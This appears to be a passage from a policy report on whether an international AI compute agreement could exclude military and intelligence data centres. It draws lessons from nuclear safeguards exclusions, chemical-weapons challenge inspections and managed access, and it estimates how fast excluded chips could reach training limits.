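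Russia's protocol follows the same pattern. The British and French protocols do allow visits, but only where an activity has a link to a non-nuclear-weapon state, so they need no separate security exclusion. France also accepts inspection of all its civilian nuclear material by Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Britain replaced its protocol when it left the European system at the end of 2020.

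The table combines the James Martin Center's comparison with facility counts from Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024).

| State | Additional protocol in force | Visits under the protocol | Facilities under IAEA safeguards, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 2009 | Yes, unless Washington invokes the exclusion | One storage site |
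| China | March 2002 | None | One power reactor, one enrichment plant |
| Russia | October 2007 | None | One storage site |
| Britain | April 2004, replaced December 2020 | Only for activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | One enrichment plant, two storage sites |
| France | April 2004 | Only for activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | One fuel plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant |

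China was the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring an additional protocol into force, almost seven years before the United States, but its commitments were among the most limited. If China modelled its approach to AI on its nuclear safeguards agreements, it might offer a list of data centres of its own choosing and reports on its dealings with other countries. The agreements are only a rough guide, because China made them when it had a small nuclear industry and little reason to bargain over inspections.

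### How many sites inspectors actually visit

The IAEA has applied safeguards at few of the many sites the United States lists as eligible. Biden told the Senate that until 1994 the agency had applied them to two power reactors and two fuel plants out of 250 eligible facilities. He called the arrangement "more symbolic than real". From 1993 until at least 2004, inspectors went only where the United States had asked for them, mainly to monitor material it no longer needed for weapons.

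Later figures are similar. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, reported in December 2020 that the IAEA had inspected 12 NRC-licensed facilities since 1980 and had selected none since 2010 (NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*). Four more sent accounting reports but were not inspected. The IAEA's list for 2023 named one American storage site, at Savannah River in South Carolina, which once made plutonium for bombs.

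The five nuclear-weapon states together had ten facilities under safeguards in 2022. India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, had sixteen. The IAEA's 2023 list includes more than sixty power reactors in Japan, counting planned and closed ones. These totals are a crude measure of inspection work, since the huge French reprocessing plant at La Hague requires far more of it than a small research reactor. They also don't show how often facilities are inspected, and Hiroshima for Global Peace notes that the IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in the nuclear-weapon states.

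The exclusion alone does not explain the low American number. The 250 facilities that Biden mentioned had already passed the security review, and the IAEA could have chosen more of them but had little reason to. American officials told the Senate committee that they did not expect it to "waste scarce resources" in a country that is allowed to have nuclear weapons anyway. The IAEA tends to choose American plants that trade internationally or that can help it develop methods for use elsewhere.

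The IAEA's conclusions about the five nuclear-weapon states are correspondingly limited. For 2024, it reported on "nuclear material in selected facilities" and did not try to judge whether the states had declared everything. The agreements also let these states withdraw material from safeguards. For 2022, the IAEA stated that France, Russia and Britain had withdrawn none from the selected facilities, but it gave no such assurance about China or the United States.

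### Submarine fuel in states without nuclear weapons

The NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to have nuclear explosives, but it does not forbid other military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of these states' standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, therefore lets them take material out of safeguards while they use it for a permitted military purpose.

The state must first tell the IAEA about the activity. It must confirm that the use breaks no promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, such as a condition set by a foreign supplier, and that it will not use the material for explosives while safeguards are suspended. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement identifying, as far as possible, when or under what circumstances safeguards will stop. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material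 outside safeguards, and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA's consent covers timing, procedures and reporting, but does not involve approving the military activity or learning its secrets. Paragraph 14 still gives the IAEA far more than Article 1.b does, because the IAEA knows how much material has left safeguards and has to agree on the terms.

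No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia opened talks on such an arrangement in 2023. Under a plan with the United States and Britain, Australia is to receive nuclear-powered submarines whose sealed reactors carry enough weapons-grade uranium for the life of the boat. Each reactor may hold several hundred kilograms of it. The IAEA's rough measure of what a first bomb would require is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors would lose direct sight of enough material for many bombs, possibly for three decades.

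Several features of the plan reduce the danger. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the submarines, and it will receive the reactors as complete welded units. Removing the fuel would be slow, would disable an expensive submarine, and would still leave Australia without a plant for turning the fuel into a weapon. In 1997, Australia also became the first state to bring an additional protocol into force, so inspectors can look for such a plant elsewhere in the country.

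Brazil is a harder case. It is developing its own naval reactor and fuel, and its navy enriches uranium. The fuel would be low-enriched and much less useful for a bomb, but Brazil has the means to enrich it further. Brazil has no additional protocol and, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, has not begun to negotiate one. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, contains a provision similar to paragraph 14, and Brazil has been discussing the necessary procedures with the IAEA.

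Negotiators in the Brazilian talks have to settle where military activity begins. The navy's enrichment laboratories and the land-based prototype of the submarine reactor are both on the IAEA's list for 2023. If safeguards stop only when fuel enters a submarine, inspectors can follow the uranium through enrichment and fuel production, and measure what leaves. If a government could also treat fuel production as military, inspectors would lose track of the uranium at a stage when it is easier to divert. Australia avoids most of this problem by importing its reactors.

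China has objected to the Australian plan at the IAEA and wants member states to discuss it collectively. It has obvious strategic reasons to oppose the submarines. Still, China has asked for wider scrutiny of an exclusion that would benefit a rival's ally, even though its own protocol allows no visits, and it might do the same over AI.

### What an exclusion costs

The harm from excluding military activities depends on what the inspected state has promised. The NPT allows the United States to make nuclear weapons and sets no limit on them, so finding an undeclared weapons plant there would not expose a violation of the treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reached the same conclusion in 2004, writing that there was little for the IAEA "to discover here". The exclusion still gives other states an unequal bargain and leaves the IAEA with incomplete information.

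The same exclusion would be far more damaging in the long-discussed treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Brill's letter rules out location-specific environmental sampling at any current or former American weapons production site, where inspectors would most want to look for renewed production.

Submarine fuel falls between these cases. Australia and Brazil have promised not to build bombs, so secretly diverting the fuel to weapons would break the treaty's central rule. But the IAEA would know how much uranium had left safeguards and could compare it with what came back. The exclusion would delay detection, perhaps by decades, but would not make it impossible.

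If an AI agreement only required states to declare commercial training runs, the harm from excluding military clusters could be closer to that of the American nuclear exclusion, provided that companies could not move their runs into those clusters. The harm would be greater under an agreement that capped all large training runs, because a state could use an excluded cluster for the runs the agreement forbade. Counting the chips as they left and returned, as paragraph 14 does with uranium, would help much less than it does for submarines, because a chip used in a forbidden training run comes back unchanged, whereas uranium put into a bomb would be missing from the returned fuel.

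## Excluding military and intelligence computing from an AI agreement

Negotiators who want to exclude military and intelligence computing from an AI agreement have to define it. Nuclear negotiators could exclude particular plants and batches of uranium. AI chips are harder to sort because they move easily between civilian and military work. Negotiators could define excluded computing by its owner, its site, the work's classification or purpose, or the model involved. Each definition gives inspectors something to check, but also gives a government some way to exempt ordinary AI development from inspection.

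### Owner, site, classification and model

An ownership rule would exclude computers that belong to a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. Inspectors could check ownership against purchase contracts and chip serial numbers without learning anything about the work. But governments rent much of their computing. In the data centre imagined earlier, the agency in the third hall rents its 5,000 chips from a company, so the rule would leave them open to inspection. Washington would probably ask to add computers it leases or funds, as the Pentagon does in its definition for nuclear inspections. A government could then exempt a company's whole training cluster by leasing it and letting the company's engineers carry on as before.

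*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses an even wider definition, counting as military any AI system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. The paper argues for bringing these systems under arms control, and a wide definition suits that purpose. If an AI agreement used the same definition for its military exclusion, it would exclude every commercial chatbot that a soldier uses.

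An exemption based on sites is easier to verify. The parties agree on a list of exempt buildings, inspectors visit everything else, and satellites can show whether a listed building has grown. But a rival could use the list to choose targets, so an intelligence agency might refuse to supply it. A larger problem is that the exemption doesn't limit what people do inside the listed sites. A company could build its next computing cluster on an exempt air base, and inspectors would have no right to visit it.

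If the agreement exempted classified work, inspectors would stay away from anything the host government had classified. They could ask for proof that the classification paperwork exists, but could not read the material to judge whether it deserved protection, so an official could hide a training run by classifying it. Officials may also classify too much without meaning to deceive anyone. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memo in which the Pentagon blames its own outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" and calls them a danger to its mission.

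A rule about models would exclude named systems, such as a version of a commercial model that its developer has tuned for an army. Inspectors could compare a hash of the weights on a computer with the hash in a register. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so every update would need a new entry. The rule is also poorly suited to a limit on training, because no finished model exists to register when a run begins. A company could declare its next general-purpose model to be military, train it without inspection, and later sell a slightly altered copy.

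### Purpose, and two European examples

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines its exclusions by purpose. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The kind of organisation makes no difference, so the exclusion covers a contractor as well as a ministry. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion considerably. According to the act's recitals, the act still covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system that is used, even temporarily, for civilian work or policing.

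The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence. Each party may also decline to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", provided that these activities respect international law and the party's democratic institutions. This test is looser than the European Union's, because an activity related to national security can also have other purposes.

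Neither text creates international inspections. Under the AI Act, the European Commission and national authorities supervise companies, while parties to the convention report to one another on what they have done. So the drafters did not have to work out how a foreign inspector would check a claim about purpose.

A test based on purpose would be difficult to apply in an agreement about training. Purpose is easiest to check when someone sells or uses a system, because by then there is a customer and a task, but a large training run happens earlier. Developers usually train a general-purpose model once and adapt it afterwards, and the same weights can draft letters for a supply clerk or rank targets for an artillery officer. An inspector with full access to the code might still be unable to tell whether a run was military, because the developer might not have decided how the model would be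 used.

A developer could also describe the run as defence research and look for civilian customers later. In Europe, the AI Act would then apply to the product. Applying a training cap at that point would be too late, because the forbidden run would already be over.

### Military work on commercial systems

By late 2026 the American armed forces were using models from the same companies that served the public. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users in July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). At the end of August, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By then the Pentagon was offering the new models to three million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military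 and civilian workers access*, 2026).

The Pentagon also runs commercial frontier models on its classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes how it changed suppliers. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes", and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. By September, officials had moved about 90% of the classified work to other companies' models, including the work on Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence system. If an agreement had excluded a list of named military models, the Pentagon would have had to replace most of the list within the year.

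Fujimoto and Benz point to similar partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies, and to a Pentagon plan to use AI to interpret information for commanders and connect nuclear command systems to the same network. The Pentagon would have good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from such systems. But the companies that supply them also train models for civilian customers, and an agreement would have to cover that training.

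Cloud companies also run computers on both sides of the boundary. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched this service in June 2026 and offered American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. Amazon keeps its classified cloud regions for the government separate from the public internet, which makes it easier for a state to exclude those computers and still admit inspectors to the company's ordinary data centres.

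However, a company can train a model in a commercial data centre and then copy it to an isolated military one. Armed forces that obtain their models this way need many chips to run them but few to train them. An exclusion for running finished models would therefore meet much of the need these reports describe. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that states probably did not yet run large secret AI facilities, but warned that governments might build them as they recognised AI's value.

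Public evidence about China is thinner and older. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, for military use. In October 2025 it reported that the Chinese military had requested models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, in tenders. Neither report gives the amount or location of the computing the Chinese armed forces use.

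China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the 2010s. It encourages the armed forces, companies and universities to share technology, staff and facilities. This would complicate an exclusion defined by owner or purpose. Beijing could claim that a university cluster with some military users belonged inside the exclusion. Washington could cite the same policy to argue that no large Chinese cluster was purely civilian, and demand to inspect all of them. However, the policy does not make every Chinese AI company part of the military, and American companies work for the Pentagon without a similar policy.

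### How quickly excluded chips could reach a training limit

The danger from an exclusion depends heavily on how many chips it covers. A cluster completes a training run in the time

T = C / (N × p × u)

where C is the total FLOP of the run, N is the number of chips and p is the peak speed of each chip. The utilisation, u, is the share of that peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 operations a second, or about 4 × 10^18. They reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

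| Excluded H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Negotiators can also use the formula to find how many chips a state could exclude if a forbidden run had to take at least a year. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a state could exclude about 80 chips. The number rises in proportion to the limit, to about 8,000 chips for 10^26 and 80,000 for 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a stated size, one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Excluding 10,000 chips would therefore make the strictest proposal ineffective, but under the two loosest a forbidden run would take about eight years. The one-year minimum is arbitrary, and the parties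 would need to estimate how long it would take them to notice a violation and respond.

The times in the table are only rough. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit, when they calculate what 16 H100s could do. Those assumptions would divide every time in the table by 2.5. A forbidden run would take longer than the table shows if military work kept some of the chips busy, or if spreading the run over several sites kept utilisation below 40%.

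A cheating state could also copy a finished commercial model into the excluded site and train it further, which is called post-training. Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training for models that predate the agreement. Ten thousand excluded chips would reach that limit in seven hours.

Better algorithms make any fixed allowance less safe over time. If computing needs fall threefold each year, the rate mentioned earlier, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. 10,000 excluded chips could then train it in 11 days instead of 292. To keep the original delay of a year, the parties would by then have to cut the allowance from 8,000 chips to about 300.

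Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing required by a factor of 7.2. Researchers at an excluded site might make a similar discovery and keep it secret. The other side would then use too high a value of C and think the allowance much safer than it was.

### A draft agreement without a military exclusion

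The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 has no military exclusion. The institute is an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Article IV bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for training above 10^22, and limits post-training. Developers must give inspectors supervised access to the code and data for any run that needs approval. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse.

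Article V requires each state to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, including military ones, and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. The state must report the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It must update this register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Article VII provides for continuous checks on how declared chips are used. Paragraph 5 lets the agreement's technical body adapt them for sensitive national-security facilities. These might have more automated monitoring, stricter security procedures and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that some of their data centres may do nothing related to AI. They still want inspectors to verify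 that these sites are not breaking the limits, but worry that other states may consider the different treatment unfair.

Paragraph 3 gives the owner of a sensitive site a reason to cooperate. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or instruments must confirm that they stay off. By contrast, when the United States invokes its nuclear exclusion, the IAEA can do little more, and the site keeps operating.

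Paragraph 5 might help a military site less than it appears to. Article IV makes no exception for sensitive facilities, so a military site would have to admit a rival's inspectors whenever it wanted to train a model above 10^22 FLOP. Ten thousand H100-equivalents would reach that threshold in about 42 minutes. Lighter access would mostly suit sites that run finished models or do no AI work.

The United States and China could also avoid the checks, because both are first members of the council that governs the agreement and each can veto the technical body's decisions. If that body ordered an American intelligence agency to switch off its chips, Washington could veto the order. Paragraph 5 could then become self-judging for council members, while every other state would have to accept the technical body's decision. The drafters could prevent this by barring a state from vetoing decisions about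 its own sites.

### Total exclusion or targeted checks

A total exclusion would keep inspectors out of every military and intelligence facility and require no information about the computing there. It would be easy to administer and would protect secrets well. But the other side would have to assume that every excluded chip could be used for a forbidden run. It could accept that risk if the exclusion were very small, or if the agreement covered only the declaration of commercial runs.

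Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider almost the opposite arrangement, in which inspectors check military facilities and leave civilian ones alone. They discuss a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and reliably record what the chip had done. States worried about military AI might fit these devices only at known military and other sensitive sites. Aarne and Petrie suggest that in many cases states may trust their intelligence services to find all the sites that matter, and so would not need to verify civilian computing.

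Their argument works best for rules on the military use of AI, such as a rule that a human must approve a drone's attack. Even there, Aarne and Petrie warn that some dangerous military uses may have no easily detectable site, and that civilian computers could do military work. The argument is weaker for a limit on training, because a developer could break the limit on a civilian cluster as easily as on a military one. Inspectors would therefore have to visit both.

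Intelligence services would also need to find small sites, which satellites may miss. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out that a state has deliberately hidden a cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If an agreement banned runs of 10^24 FLOP or more, a cluster of 10,000 could complete a forbidden run in three days. Their estimate rests on public research, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites.

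Chip sales provide another check. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a useful upper limit on what a state could hide, but it is still ten times the size of the largest cluster in the table above.

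*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail. It concludes that states could verify rules for computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but it expects only limited verification of AI inside weapons even after five years of work.

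Their findings support a narrower exclusion than either government might first request. Negotiators could leave out the computers inside drones, missiles and ships, which are hard to inspect and usually too small to train a frontier model, so foreign engineers would not examine weapons. They could keep military data centres in the agreement, which would require armies to accept some checks on their largest computers, with special protection for the secrets there.

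### Limits on an exclusion

If a frontier state insists on excluding some data centres as well, the other parties could ask it to accept limits. Inspectors would have to enter the site to check some of these limits, but could check others from outside.

#### A cap on chips

A cap would limit the total computing capacity that a state could exclude. It should apply to all excluded sites together, or a state could multiply its allowance by opening more of them. It should also be measured in H100-equivalents, because a cap on the number of chips would loosen with every new generation of hardware.

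Outsiders could roughly check compliance with a large cap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Satellites could therefore help enforce a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but not the cap of 80 that a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require.

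Inspectors could get a better count by tracking chips from the factory. This is realistic because the supply chain depends on few companies. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each shipment as it entered an excluded site without following it inside. They would still have to count the chips already there, and China's growing domestic chip industry would have to accept the same tracking.

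#### Declared boundaries

The agreement could require a state to declare the exact boundaries of every excluded site when it joins. This would prevent the state from calling a building military only after an inspector had asked to see it. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear forces, provides a precedent, since the two sides exchanged the coordinates and diagrams of their missile sites in a classified agreement. An AI agreement could likewise keep its list of excluded sites secret from other states.

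Satellites could show new construction at the boundary, but inspectors would need a visit, or records of power supplies and equipment, to detect a change of use inside an existing building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes checking that data centres have no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters. At a partly excluded site, inspectors could do this by comparing measurements of the open halls with the building plans.

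#### Separate buildings

A stricter rule would require excluded computers to have their own building, with its own power and cooling. In the imagined data centre, the intelligence agency would move out of the third hall. Inspectors could then see everything the company kept, and satellites could help estimate the capacity of the agency's building separately. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. START I similarly forbade the two sides to keep long-range missiles at space-launch sites.

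Outsiders could check that large buildings are separate better than they could check almost any other limit, though they could not see buried cables between them. The burden would fall mainly on the government, which could no longer rent spare capacity in a shared hall at short notice. It might also object that a separate building is easier to attack. Agencies that already use isolated classified clouds would have less to change.

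#### Limits on network links

The parties could limit how fast data moves between an excluded site and the outside, so that the site's chips could not join a larger training run elsewhere. Scher and colleagues treat machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. If developers trained a model with 100 billion weights at two sites, and the sites exchanged a 16-bit update for every weight after each step, they would have to send 1.6 trillion bits each way. That would take 64 seconds over a link carrying 25 gigabits a second, so a step that would otherwise take 10 seconds would take 74.

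Newer training methods avoid much of this delay. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, groups of chips can work alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. With an exchange every 500 steps, the same link would lengthen the run by about 1%. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss in efficiency. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could combine for a large run. The parties could set a much lower limit on the link, but a military site also needs to send and receive data for its ordinary work.

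It would be more useful to divide the site's own chips into small groups with slow links between them, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for data centres in general. This would suit armed forces that only run models they get from companies. But inspectors would have to enter the building to examine the cables, and then return or leave cameras to make sure nobody replaced the cables. They could measure the traffic on external cables from a room at the edge of the site, but they could not do either job by satellite.

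#### A ban on moving models out

The parties could let commercial models enter an excluded site but forbid any model to leave. A company would then gain less by moving its training there, since it could not sell the resulting model. Monitoring the site's network cables would not reliably enforce this rule. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, so someone could carry them out on a pocket-sized drive.

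Aarne and Petrie suggest building the ban into the hardware, so that approved chips would not send weights to unapproved ones. But the site would have to install trusted devices on its most secret computers, and a thief might need to defeat only one of them to get a model out. Inspectors could also require companies to show that each model they offer to the public came from a verified training run. That would expose a company that sold a model from an excluded site, but not a government that kept the model for itself.

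Even a perfect ban would do little for an agreement meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, because the government could still train that system at the excluded site and use it there.

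## How managed access works at sensitive sites

If an agreement does not exclude a sensitive site, inspectors can visit it under managed access. The most detailed rules for such visits are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, including the United States and China. The convention bans chemical weapons everywhere, so it puts no military site off limits. Its negotiators had to work out how foreign inspectors could search a military laboratory for nerve gas without learning about everything else in it.

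### From request to arrival

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. An annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes this right as a complement to routine inspections, which cover only the plants that states have declared.

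The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The requesting state names the country, the type and size of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind its suspicion. It can hold back the exact location at first, but the OPCW must tell the host where the site is at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, it must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and three-quarters of all its members, or 31, must vote to stop. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members decline to block it.

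The OPCW's director-general chooses the team, which may not include nationals of the accusing state or the host. The accuser may send an observer, who can stay in touch with its embassy throughout. The host can refuse the observer, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their report. If the United States and China copied the nationality rule for AI, neither would have to admit the other's engineers as inspectors. By contrast, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors representing both countries to be present for large training runs.

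### At the fence

After the team lands, the host has to meet a series of deadlines.

| Hours after landing | What the host must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 | Begun to record every vehicle leaving the site |
| 24 | Accepted the boundary in the request or proposed another |
| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 | Let the inspectors inside |

The inspection may last up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more. The host can delay entry by disputing the boundary. The boundary it proposes instead must enclose the whole requested area, so the host can keep the inspectors further back but cannot exclude any building in that area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary stands. The procedure is faster at plants the host has already declared. At most of these, the inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing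 before they go in may last no more than three hours.

The inspectors can work outside the fence while they wait. They may take air, soil and waste water samples in a strip 50 metres wide, photograph traffic, and look inside departing vehicles under managed access. They may not search people or departing private cars. This restriction matters little at a chemical plant, because a production line is too large to remove that way, but it would matter at a data centre, where a model fits on a portable drive.

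### What the host may cover, and what it owes in return

Once the inspectors are inside, they and the host negotiate how much they may see in each place. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional obligations on property and searches permit, but it may also protect its national security. The annex lists several ways to do so:

- removing sensitive papers from offices;
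- covering displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- logging off computers and switching off instruments that display data;
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals or their breakdown products;
- letting the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, and opening only those;
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of the site.

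Most of these measures hide little that matters to a chemical inspector. Covering a computer does not stop inspectors from checking for nerve gas, and a laboratory can test a wipe sample for the gas without identifying the rocket fuel on the same bench. But logging off the computers at a data centre would hide the activity that inspectors had come to check.

A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way, such as by lifting one corner of a cover. Suppose a workshop is suspected of making nerve gas, but the host will not let inspectors near the missile-guidance equipment inside. The host could let them view the room from the doorway and give them a wipe sample from the ventilation duct. Making nerve gas requires reaction vessels and strong ventilation, and it leaves residues, so this evidence would resolve much of the suspicion.

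The host may not use secrecy to conceal a violation, but inspectors often cannot tell whether it has done so without seeing what is covered. The annex names nobody to settle such a dispute on the spot. The inspectors report how much access and cooperation they received, and the Executive Council later decides whether the host broke the convention.

### Who has the last word

Inspectors do not enter by force, so a host can physically keep them out of a room under any treaty. The treaties differ in whether the host may lawfully refuse entry and in who judges what a refusal means.

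Article 7 of the IAEA's model Additional Protocol requires that, whatever the host covers, managed access still let the IAEA do what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA can visit without a vote or an accusation by another state. If its inspectors are already visiting a site, it can ask for access there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. It must normally let the state explain a discrepancy first, but can skip that step if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. If the IAEA is not satisfied, it can say so and take the matter to its Board of Governors.

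The United States has more control under its own version of the protocol, because it decides when and where managed access applies, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives the host the most protection. At least 30 of the 51 members of its planned Executive Council must vote for an inspection, according to the text published by the CTBTO (2023), the body preparing to carry out the treaty. This means 22 members could stop an inspection by withholding their votes, whereas under the chemical convention an inspection goes ahead if the council is divided.

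The inspectors may search a continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The host may declare restricted sites within that area, of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. The inspectors can place instruments at the edge of a restricted site and look in. Before entering, they must show that they cannot do the necessary work from outside. They must generally stay out of buildings until the council has let the inspection continue, which can take about four weeks. Even then, the host may forbid entry to a building "in exceptional cases and with reasonable justification".

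| | What it takes to start | Time until inspectors get in | Who judges a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention | A state's request, unless 31 of 41 council members object | Up to 108 hours after landing | The Executive Council, after the visit |
| IAEA model protocol | The IAEA's own decision | Usually 24 hours after notice | The IAEA, then its Board |
| Test-ban treaty | A state's request and 30 of 51 council votes | Up to six days to reach the country, and weeks more for buildings | The Executive Council, after the visit |

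The test-ban rules suit a search for an underground explosion, where most of the evidence is in the ground or the air. They would be a poor model for AI inspections, because the evidence is inside buildings and a single restricted site could cover a large data-centre campus. The rules are also unused, because the treaty cannot enter into force until the United States, China and several other states ratify it.

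### A right that no state has used

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW has handled suspicions in other ways, including special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes responses to compliance problems ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance, and considers them successful. The lack of challenge inspections therefore does not prove that the system failed. The threat of one may have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure how many.

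Syria is the hardest case to explain that way. A gas attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 killed about 43 people. Two years later, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined that option, which was still untried. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected state, as Russia backed Syria.

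The procedure may also discourage requests. The accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to be innocent. The Executive Council can consider charging the accuser for an abusive request. OPCW staff may not open an investigation unless a state asks for one (OPCW, 2025).

These problems would be worse in an AI agreement because the most likely suspects would be the United States and China. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, under which unusual computing activity would start an inspection without an accusation. Someone would still have to set the threshold, and the two countries would bargain hard over it.

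Practice inspections are the nearest thing to a test of managed access. In the late 1980s Britain held several at its own military sites and used the results to argue for managed access while states were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials covered sensitive equipment while colleagues playing inspectors looked for signs of chemical weapons. Such trials show that a cooperative host can protect its secrets and still let inspectors see a good deal. They are weak evidence about a hostile host, since both teams worked for the same government and nobody was hiding a banned weapon.

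The OPCW still trains its inspectors for real inspections. In May 2025, 13 of them practised reconnaissance and sampling with live chemical agents in Slovakia, and a month earlier 18 had taken a course in negotiation. But 51 member states had not named the airports or border crossings where a team could enter, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies, so paperwork might take up the first hours of a real inspection.

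### Iraq's presidential sites, 1998

Iraq is the best-known case of a government obtaining special access rules for its most sensitive sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched the country for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq kept the inspectors out of the presidential palaces, citing its sovereignty. In February 1998, with the United States threatening to bomb, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and signed a memorandum on access. It set special procedures for eight presidential sites (United Nations, 1998), and the Security Council endorsed it a week later.

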